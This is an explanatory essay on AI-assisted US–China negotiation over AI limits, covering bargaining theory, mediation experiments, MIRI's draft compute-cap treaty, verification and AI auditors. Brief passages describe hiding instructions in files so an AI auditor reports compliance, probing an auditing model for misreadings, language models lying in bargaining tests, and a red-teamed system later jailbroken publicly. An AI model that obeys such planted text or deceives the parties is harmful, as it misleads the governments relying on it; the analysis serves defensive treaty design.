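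Narrow deals could also make a broader one harder to reach. At a 7% risk, the model has a small bargaining zone for ending the race, but if an incident channel lowered the risk to 6%, that zone would disappear. By their own estimates, the two states would then be better off with the channel and the race than with a treaty. That would be a bad outcome if they had underestimated the remaining danger. Sisson is more hopeful and thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The 1963 partial test ban gives some support to both views. More arms control treaties followed, but the superpowers also tested more weapons than before.

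### The case for a strict limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it.

At that level of risk, most of the difficulties in the model disappear. Once the risk passes about 44%, the United States would rather give up the prize entirely than race for it. China, which expects less from the race, would give it up at about 29%. The two states would not need to agree on who was ahead or how to divide the gains, because neither would expect to gain anything by winning.

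MIRI and Chan can therefore both be right. Chan is predicting what governments will do given their present beliefs, while MIRI is arguing about what would serve them if its view of the danger is correct. But many AI researchers think the risk is far lower, and a treaty would require presidents and generals to accept an estimate at or near MIRI's. Convincing only one government would be of limited help. If China still saw no risk, it would want compensation worth 40 for giving up the race, and a halt would produce no prize from which to compensate it.

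### Arms control or a cartel?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned essays from Kreps and colleagues on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The contributors mostly look for measures that go further than a hotline but stop short of a halt. According to the editors' introduction, they broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the "dead zone" mentioned earlier. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets. On this view, the two states might both want a limit but be unable to check that it was being followed.

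The contributors disagree about what would happen in a race with no treaty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when each state is unsure what its rival can do, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. In the model, openness would help by bringing the two estimates of winning closer together. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security, which would raise *r*. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger. But a fast race would probably also be secretive, so Kreps's proposal may bring speed without openness.

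James Fearon argues that AGI will not let any country safely attack a well-armed nuclear power. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than many people assume. Suppose nuclear weapons protect the loser well enough that winning is worth 75 and losing 25. At a 5% risk, racing would then be worth 56.75 to the United States and 37.75 to China. The total is below 100, so a deal is possible at a level of risk that ruled it out before. But leaders would have to believe him. Karl Mueller's essay stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think AGI can do, and a state that wrongly expected its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first.

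Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable, without limiting AI capabilities. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments could pay more for compliant products and shut others out of lucrative markets. The editors think this approach avoids a technically intractable problem but would be politically difficult.

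The technical problem may remain. A government could hide a military system by running an ordinary commercial model on unmarked chips, and an inspector would notice only by seeing what the model was doing. Countries and companies excluded from the cartel could also become more determined to build their own models. The cartel's members would still be racing, because they could keep making their models more capable.

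## Would states tell a mediating machine the truth?

Only the two governments know how they rate the risk of a catastrophe and their own chances in a race. A mediator would have to ask them, and it could base its search for a deal only on their answers.

As the earlier example of X and Y showed, states can hide a possible deal by exaggerating their walk-away values, and they may still be tempted to do so with a mediator. Under Nash's rule, the mediator proposes the 75–70 package if both states honestly report 55. If Y claims 75 instead, only one of the 27 packages still passes, the one worth 60 to X and 80 to Y, so Y gains 10 points by lying. X can gain 15 points by claiming 80, which leaves only the 90–60 package. If both lie, no package passes and each state gets its walk-away value.

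| Points for X and Y | Y is honest | Y claims 75 |
|---|---|---|
| X is honest | 75, 70 | 60, 80 |
| X claims 80 | 90, 60 | 55, 55 |

Each state does better by lying if it expects the other to be honest, so mutual honesty is unstable. If neither can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which X lies two thirds of the time and Y three quarters of the time. Both states then lie at once in half of negotiations, and in those cases the mediator reports that no deal exists when there are several.

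### Why a better rule can't fix this

A designer could replace Nash's rule with one that rewards honesty, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that doing so always has a drawback. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range of possible values for the other. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and any value within them is possible, so neither party can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Each cares only about its average gain in money.

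Under these conditions, no procedure can be efficient, voluntary and truthful without money from outside. Efficient means that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Voluntary means that neither party expects to lose by taking part, and truthful means that neither can gain by misreporting its value if the other is honest.

Allowing the parties to lie doesn't get around the theorem. If both sides exaggerate predictably when they haggle, a program could ask each for its true value, work out how that party would have exaggerated, and produce the same result. Neither would have a reason to lie to the program, because it already exaggerates for them. Economists call this the revelation principle. It extends the theorem to every bargaining procedure, including any that a future AI system might invent.

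One way to get honest answers is to charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither party's answer then affects its own price. But if the object is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and somebody else has to provide the missing 0.3. In general, the smallest average subsidy that makes an efficient procedure possible is

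∫ (1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)) *F*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) d*t*,

where *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) and *F*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) are the chances that the buyer's and the seller's values are below *t*, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/6. The average gain from trade is also 1/6, so the outsider would have to pay as much as the deals are worth.

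### Splitting the difference

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a procedure without a subsidy in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose again that both values lie between 0 and 1. If the seller always asked for exactly its cost, a buyer with a value of 0.8 would do best to bid about 0.53. It would lose some sales, but its average gain would be a third higher than if it bid 0.8. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than its cost. The standard equilibrium, in which both prices follow straight-line formulas, is

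seller's price = (2/3)*c* + 1/4,

buyer's price = (2/3)*v* + 1/12,

where *c* is the seller's cost and *v* is the buyer's value. A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62. A seller with a cost of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and they trade at 0.60. If the seller's cost is 0.6, it asks for 0.65 and there is no sale, although a sale would have been worth 0.2 to the two of them.

By these formulas, the parties trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, or about 28%, whereas two honest parties would trade half the time. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so the parties still realise about 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this example, so an AI mediator could not either, however well it searched. If its owner ran it for profit, the most profitable rule would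 arrange a sale only when *v* exceeded *c* by at least 1/2, losing half of the possible gain.

Missing the deals with the smallest gains could matter greatly for AI. In the model of the race between the United States and China, the zone of possible agreement was 12 points wide at a 10% risk of catastrophe and 44 points wide at a 20% risk. If each government knew only that the other's minimum share was between 0 and 100, splitting the difference would produce a deal only when the zone was at least 25 points wide. It would therefore work at a 20% risk but fail at 10%.

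### How far this applies to states

Nobody can force the United States or China to sign a treaty, and no outsider could afford to pay them enough that they would lose nothing by telling the truth. Other parts of the theorem fit states less well.

Governments spy on each other, which narrows the ranges. The threshold in the example is a quarter of the range, so if intelligence reduced the uncertainty from 100 points to a shared band of 40, the threshold would fall to 10 and the 12-point deal would go through. If both sides became certain that a deal existed, the theorem would no longer apply, because a mediator could propose terms known to suit both sides without asking them anything. However, it is easier for spies to count data centres than to learn what terms a president would accept.

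Governments may also dislike risk, contrary to the theorem's assumption. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A plausible reason is that bluffing risks losing the deal, and a government that dreads an uncontrolled race has less to gain from taking that risk for slightly better terms. An earlier draft of the paper lists other exceptions, including one that needs large expected gains and an uninformed third party to balance the budget.

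Treaties also cover many issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the problem to two assets and finds that the answer depends on who owns them. When each party owns one, an efficient procedure can exist if the pair is worth more together than separately, because each party is eager to buy what the other has. No such procedure exists if having one asset makes the other less useful. When one party owns both assets, these results are reversed. Treaty terms aren't assets that one government hands to another, so the result doesn't apply directly. But it shows that adding issues, which opened a zone of possible agreement for X and Y, won't always make honesty easier to achieve.

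Settling many similar issues together is more promising. Suppose two governments have to settle 100 small questions about incident reporting, and everyone knows that each government cares strongly about half of them. The mediator could let each government mark only 50 questions as important. Marking a trivial question would waste a mark, so each government would do best by being nearly honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that with a large number of independent copies of a decision, a limit like this makes the loss from private information negligible. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the published version but confirmed that the share of lies still shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows.

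The 100 points that X and Y divide among their issues are also a budget, but they don't limit what either state can claim as its walk-away value. A treaty on compute caps would have only a few issues, and the cap would matter much more than the rest.

Finally, states deal with each other repeatedly, and a government with a reputation for lying may find it harder to get agreements later. This deters lies that others can expose, but a false walk-away value is hard to expose because nobody sees which offers a government would have accepted. States can also resume talks after a failure. In theory, parties that keep bargaining may eventually reach every good deal, but the delay reduces the value of those deals enough that the parties do no better overall than the theorem allows. In an AI race, a deal that arrives two years late could be worth very little.

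### How keeping secrets can help

A mediator can still improve on direct talks by controlling what each side learns. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a dispute in which each side knows its own strength but not its rival's. The mechanism is easier to follow with the numbers used for the experiment in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020).

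Two states dispute 100 points, and a war would destroy 30 of them. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war, two states of equal strength would get 35 points each, while a strong state would get all 70 against a weak one. Each state tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong, and the mediator follows a published rule.

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
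|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong state five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A weak state that tells the truth gets 43.75 points on average. If it claims to be strong, it gets more when its rival is weak but risks a disastrous war when its rival is strong, and its average is still 43.75, so it has no reason to lie. A strong state that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The chance that the rival is weak is three in seven, which makes war worth exactly 50 on average, so the strong state has no reason to refuse. If it knew its rival was weak, it would fight, because war would then be worth 70.

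If everyone follows the rule, the states avoid war 87.5% of the time. If the mediator's proposals revealed what each side had reported, they would avoid it at most 80% of the time. Hörner and colleagues also proved that a mediator who can only recommend a settlement prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose one. This result is encouraging for a bargaining assistant, which cannot enforce anything.

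However, the mediator has to walk away from half the disputes in which both sides claim to be strong, even though both would prefer an even split to war. If weak states expected it to relent, they would claim to be strong too. Kydd (2003) objects in *Which Side Are You On?* that such a mediator is "really an automaton" and that a real one, who wants peace, would not deliberately let talks fail. An AI mediator would be an automaton, so it might follow the rule more reliably than a diplomat. But the two governments could restart the talks without it, and if they expected to do so, its threat to quit would have little effect.

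The result also depends on what the states are hiding. A state's strength affects what both sides would get from a war, but Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. By analogy, an AI mediator might help if the two governments were hiding how close they were to a breakthrough, but not if they were hiding how much a pause would hurt them at home.

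### People were more honest with a computer

Casella and colleagues tested the theory with 144 people, mostly undergraduates. In one part of the experiment, pairs of players sent messages about their strength directly to each other. In another, they sent the messages to a computer that followed the best rule. A screen in the laboratory displayed the rule throughout.

| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
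|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, when half of players were strong | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admitted it, when a third of players were strong | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully | 49% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as honest with the computer, but they fought just as often. Some of them still claimed to be strong, so the computer quit more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. When half of the players were strong, honest strong players also refused more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received. This was sensible because the rule makes a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, so even a little lying by others makes it better to refuse. The players lost little by departing from the theory's strategies, but together these departures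 caused many more wars. Student mediators did worse than the computer, with peace in 50% and 40% of disputes.

A designer could use a less ambitious rule that doesn't depend on hiding the other side's strength and that, in theory, would still work despite a few lies. But the computer already used such a rule when only a third of the players were strong, and it still did no better than direct messages. Professional negotiators would understand the rules better than the students did, but they would also be better at finding lies that benefit them.

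The computer in this experiment was a simple program, and the players reported their own strength. In Forethought's design, AI delegates would make the reports. They may not be honest by default, since some leading models often lied in the business-school bargaining tests. Researchers could repeat the experiment with language models as the players and check whether they also admit weakness more often when reporting confidentially.

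### Would the states believe the mediator?

The mediator in *Mediation and Peace* knows only what the parties tell it. Kydd studied a mediator that has its own information about whether one side will fight, and asked when the other side would believe the mediator's warnings.

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to say so even if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, Russia sent its envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin to Belgrade and warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes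 his decision to Russia's sympathy for Serbia, though he acknowledges another scholar disputes both that sympathy and the importance of the invasion threat.

A neutral mediator has the same problem as Haig. If it only wants to prevent a war, it will tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because a side that believes this will make concessions. Both sides know this, so they ignore the warning. In Kydd's model, a side believes a mediator's call for concessions only if the mediator partly shares its preferences and so would rather it conceded less. Kydd cites a study by Regan that found conflicts lasted longer when outside interventions were neutral than when they were biased. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because neutral outsiders tend to enter more difficult conflicts.

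An AI mediator that its developers had rewarded for reaching agreements would have the motive Kydd describes. If it told X that Y would never accept less than 70 points, X would have reason to doubt the claim. X might be more willing to believe its own delegate, which has no interest in unnecessary concessions. But the delegate would need independent evidence about Y, because the mediator must keep what Y said confidential.

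The threat of exposure could also make a mediator credible. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments have more to lose from deception when they mediate, because their media are more likely to uncover it. An AI mediator could keep records for both governments to open later. But if the governments expected those records to reveal their walk-away values, they would have another reason to lie to it about those values.

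### What secure computing can't do

Secure computing could let two governments use a shared mediator without either seeing what the other had told it. This would remove one reason to lie, the fear that a true answer will reach the other side. But a government can also lie to get better terms, and encryption does not make that lie less effective. Y would still gain 10 points by telling a perfectly secure mediator that its walk-away value was 75.

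Some of a state's answers can be checked. Forethought suggests that separate services might confirm confidential facts without revealing them, which could work for how many chips a state owns or how large a budget is. A walk-away value is harder to confirm because it is a judgement about what a government would do. An official memo stating the president's minimum terms would prove little, since the government could have written it for the mediator to read.

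Forethought's admission that lying will sometimes pay rests on "impossibility theorems" like Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Forethought notes that one way out is to give up many good deals. In the case of splitting the difference, a program could ask the buyer and the seller for their true values, arrange a sale only if the gap was at least 1/4, and set the price at (*v* + *c* + 0.5)/3. Neither party could gain by lying if the other was honest. But if the buyer reported 0.8 and the seller 0.6, the program would have to announce that there was no deal, even though a sale would be worth 0.2. Secure computing could help by preventing anyone from overriding the program or finding out about the deal it had rejected.

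Forethought would rather accept some lying than lose good deals. Good intelligence and having many small issues to negotiate could help reduce the gains from lying. Forethought also suggests making it hard for a party to tell when a lie would benefit it, but this conflicts with its plan to let the parties read the mediator's code. A government with a copy of the code could run thousands of mock negotiations before the real one and look for the lies that helped it most.

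## Can an assistant draft limits on AI that can be verified?

Even if both states told the mediator the truth, somebody would still have to turn its package into treaty text. The 75–70 package settles the inspection rules "halfway", but inspectors need to know what to count, which buildings they may enter and how much they may examine inside.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest attempt to write such details down. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its goal of halting work on superintelligence goes far beyond anything either government has accepted, but a milder treaty would need many of the same clauses. People wrote most of the text but used language models for some of the research and drafting.

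### The MIRI draft

The draft limits how many floating-point operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, when the run continues the training of an existing model | Banned |

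Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Some developers had already exceeded the cap by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The separate limit on further training is for the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty couldn't recall them, but it could try to limit how much people improve them.

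An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under it would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and maintain a list of approved training methods. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. For violations, the draft allows responses ranging from sanctions to military strikes on data centres.

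Washington and Beijing would also each use their own intelligence agencies for verification, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, so neither would have to rely on the body's conclusions. But each would receive a complete list of the other's large data centres, and its inspectors would read the code for any training run in the middle band. Sharing the lists may be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Sharing the code is a harder case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

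Several clauses come from older treaties. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty supplied the wording that lets each state check on the others with its own satellites and sensors, and that forbids states from interfering with this monitoring or deliberately hiding from it. The INF Treaty and New START, the 2010 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, have similar language. Those two treaties also left verification to the parties themselves, and the separate American and Chinese efforts follow that model. As a precedent for monitoring chip factories, Scher and colleagues cite the INF inspectors who weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles leaving missile plants. The comparison with arms control is limited because a satellite that finds a data centre can't detect what its chips are computing.

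The draft models its surprise inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. An assistant that compared the two texts could notice this difference and suggest that no state vote on an inspection of itself. It should not make that change silently, because the two governments may not sign without the veto.

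### Drafting a cap on training compute

Suppose an assistant starts from one sentence: "No party shall permit a training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations."

A limit on computation first has to define an operation. AI chips can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers can't bring the count below the actual number of operations.

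Defining a training run is harder. The draft defines it as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. This stops developers from avoiding the cap by calling their work "fine-tuning". However, the limits apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model with slightly less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, stop, and start a new run from there. A thousand H100s would finish each run in under three hours. After a hundred runs, which would take about 12 days, training would have used almost 10<sup>24</sup> operations without the developer having to report anything, and the developer could continue.

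The draft also bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which might cover this trick. But the two governments would then have to argue about what "materially" means. A clearer rule would count every operation used to train a model and any earlier model whose parameters it inherited.

That wording still leaves a gap, because a developer could train a new model on text written by a bigger one without reusing any of its parameters. The clause could also count the computation that produced the text, but so much writing online now comes from AI systems that nobody could work out the total. The assistant can't close every gap, so it has to tell the negotiators which ones remain.

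Next, the clause needs a list of places to inspect. Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in total must be in a declared facility. Chips count as a group if they share a site, are linked by a fast connection or work together on a task. Each country has 120 days to find its groups and register the location, type and number of the chips. It must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

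The assistant can now list ways around the clause and match each with a check. Most of the checks below are in the MIRI draft. The rule on adding up runs is the correction suggested above.

| Way around the cap | Check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Split one run into several | Add up all the training behind a model | Training on text from larger models |
| Move effort to later training | Lower limit for existing models, with successive runs added up | Runs on undeclared chips |
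| Disguise training as ordinary use in a declared data centre | Sensors, slower links between chips, and repeating a sample of the declared work | Work designed to fool the sample |
| Build a large secret data centre | Satellites, electricity data, chip sales records and inspections | Smuggled chips, and sites whose owner blocks an inspection |
| Connect many small groups of chips | Sales records, informants and a ban on research into this kind of training | Many groups of 16 chips or fewer |
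| Spend more computation when using a model | Tests of what existing models can do | Most of it, because the cap covers only training |
| Find more efficient training methods | List of approved methods, and interviews with researchers | Small teams and small experiments |

Small groups of chips would be especially hard to find. At 2025 prices, a hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million, and with perfect connections between them they could together reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week. Ordinary internet links would make this much slower. The draft would treat them as one illegal group, but inspectors would have to find them first. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding groups of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000 and not useful for 100. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

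The cap also does nothing about models that give better answers when they compute for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people use models would require more intrusive monitoring, and they hoped to halt progress before that became necessary. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up superintelligence development much. Models have improved considerably since then, so a government adopting the draft today would need to revisit that judgement.

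Finally, any fixed compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. If that continued for three years, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many now. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore assumes that a compute limit would slow progress without stopping it. To address this, MIRI proposes banning research that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train. A treaty without such a ban would have to keep lowering its cap or let models continue to improve.

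Language models may be good at listing loopholes in proposed rules, but a long list may still omit important ones. Forethought suggests testing the rules in simulations where some participants try to exploit them, and collecting well-documented cases of rules that failed. A good case would be the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the naval powers began competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. A model that predicted this from the treaty's text might have learned the history in training, so researchers would also need invented treaties with planted loopholes.

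### Can inspectors carry out the checks?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. It treats a limit on compute as a stand-in for the check governments would ideally make, whether a developer has shown that its system is safe. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write that check into a treaty.

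*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, considers four ways a state could cheat. It could lie about what its declared chips did, report the work truthfully and hope nobody noticed that it broke the rules, use declared chips for work it didn't report, or hide a whole cluster. A rational cheater would choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting each of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the cheater would hide a cluster and face about a 30% chance of being caught, so better treaty wording on the other three methods would add almost no protection.

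Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. One is security features inside the chips. Two others are devices attached from outside, such as power meters and taps on the cables between chips. The remaining three, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying, depend on people. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the real figure could be much lower.

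In a check based on the power meters, the operator of a data centre reports every job its chips performed. Inspectors use the meters to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. They then pick some of the reported jobs at random and repeat them on a small computer that both sides trust. If the results match and the reported jobs account for all the computing, none is left over for a secret training run. This works only if inspectors know how much power an efficient job should use and can recognise fake jobs designed to produce matching results. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed both as open problems.

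A simpler check is possible because chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one. Inspectors could require slow cables between the chips, which would let people use existing models but make large-scale training impractical. The check would fail if a developer found a way to train over slow cables.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI with confidence. But they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers of verification until there is much more research, testing and investment. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

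Their analysis also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A group of 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's much lower cap in 12 days, and 100 could break it in four months. A higher cap would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models. An assistant could show the two governments this choice by listing, for each possible cap, the smallest group of chips that could break it within a year and the checks likely to find a group of that size.

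### An auditor that forgets

Many of these checks require somebody to look at secrets, and Forethought proposes having an AI system do it. The inspected state and its rival would first agree on a list of questions, such as whether any model trained at a site had exceeded the cap. The AI auditor would read all the site's records and request any that seemed to be missing. It would then give both states a report with its answers, an estimate of how complete the records were, and whether it had detected any attempt to mislead it. The operators would then delete the inspected state's data from the auditor's computers.

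The wording of the questions would determine how much could leak. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, so nobody could steal a large model this way. But twenty such answers can pick out one item from a list of a million, enough to identify a secret building. A written report could reveal much more. The states would therefore need to limit both the number and the content of the questions, and replace Forethought's report with a fixed set of possible answers.

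*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would make a model trustworthy enough for this kind of task. Cryptography can already compare two secret numbers without revealing either, but it can't practically read thousands of messy documents and judge whether a company has broken a rule. A language model might be able to, but both states would have to trust the model and the machine it ran on.

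| What the states need to know | How they might find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chips have no hidden features | X-ray them and compare the images with the blueprints | Researchers still need a reliable way to make the comparison |
| The machine is running the agreed model | The hardware signs a record of its software | Full checking usually means publishing the model |
| No secrets get out | Block radio signals and allow only fixed answers | Timing and other physical clues can still leak information |
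| The auditor remembers nothing | Cut the power to memory that needs it to hold data | The H100 and its successor, the H200, don't guarantee this themselves |
| The answers are correct | Test the model beforehand | Tests can't prove that it will judge new records correctly |

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind describe the necessary properties as currently "only partially achievable". Existing secure hardware could support a basic version, but its operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between tasks. Forethought thinks the most useful versions may also need extremely reliable systems.

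As with a mediator's code, the inspected state could practise on its own copy of a published auditing model until it found records that the model misread. It might also hide an instruction to report compliance in the files, much as the winning trick in MIT's negotiation competition was to hide instructions in messages. If the states kept the model secret, at least one of them would have to trust whoever supplied it.

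Even a perfect auditor could be wrong if the inspected state gave it forged records. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a fake one. Treaty inspectors could help by comparing the records with evidence that is harder to forge, such as power readings or the number of chips in the building.

Nvidia and China's Huawei have both worked on chips with confidential computing, features meant to let several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's contributions. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. The pilot also involved willing partners, whereas China would have to consider whether American intelligence had tampered with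 an Nvidia chip, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's.

### Leaving the treaty

An assistant also has to draft the terms for ending an agreement. Finke looked at older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that defined success and ended once the parties achieved it. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

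Finke recommends that a cap on AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. MIRI's draft has no end date, though the Executive Council could change it.

The conditions for raising the cap would need as much scrutiny as the cap itself. A rule that raised the limit after two years without a serious AI accident would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. If the rule relied on safety tests instead, the tests could be too easy to pass. Finke describes one AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public,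 several people succeeded within five days.

Both proposals let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula found in the ABM Treaty, New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must destroy or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. A longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to prepare, but a state that fears being trapped may refuse to join.

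Either period helps only if the departing state respects it. Russia suspended its participation in New START without formally withdrawing. A state that expelled the inspectors while it still had 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 days to train a model with a hundred times the compute MIRI's limit allows. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft's text.

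## How much time could an assistant save?

A compute cap can also go out of date before anyone signs it. If training methods kept improving at the rate given earlier, a cap chosen at the start of five years of talks would, by the end, allow developers to train models that would have needed about 240 times as much computation when the talks began.

The models' capabilities are also changing quickly. One common measure is the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. Progress on tests doesn't translate directly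 into danger, and nobody knows how long the doubling will continue. If it did continue through a year of talks, the best models would by the end handle tasks about seven times as long.

Forethought argues that negotiators are especially likely to miss good deals when time is short, but it doesn't estimate how many months an assistant would save. The histories of three treaties allow a rough guess, because they show what the negotiators were waiting for.

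### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments had discussed a ban on chemical weapons since 1961, but the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes back to an American draft of April 1984. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, according to the Federation of American Scientists, yet it became the basis of the "rolling text", a shared draft in which diplomats recorded their agreements and disagreements.

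For much of the next seven years, the negotiators were waiting for the superpowers to change their policies. The Soviet Union accepted inspections on demand, with no right of refusal, only in August 1987, and the United States gave up the option of retaliating with chemical weapons only in May 1991. Some of the time went on practical work that drafters couldn't skip. In February 1989, for example, American officials held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find a routine that would satisfy inspectors without disrupting the business. Other countries then ran their own trials.

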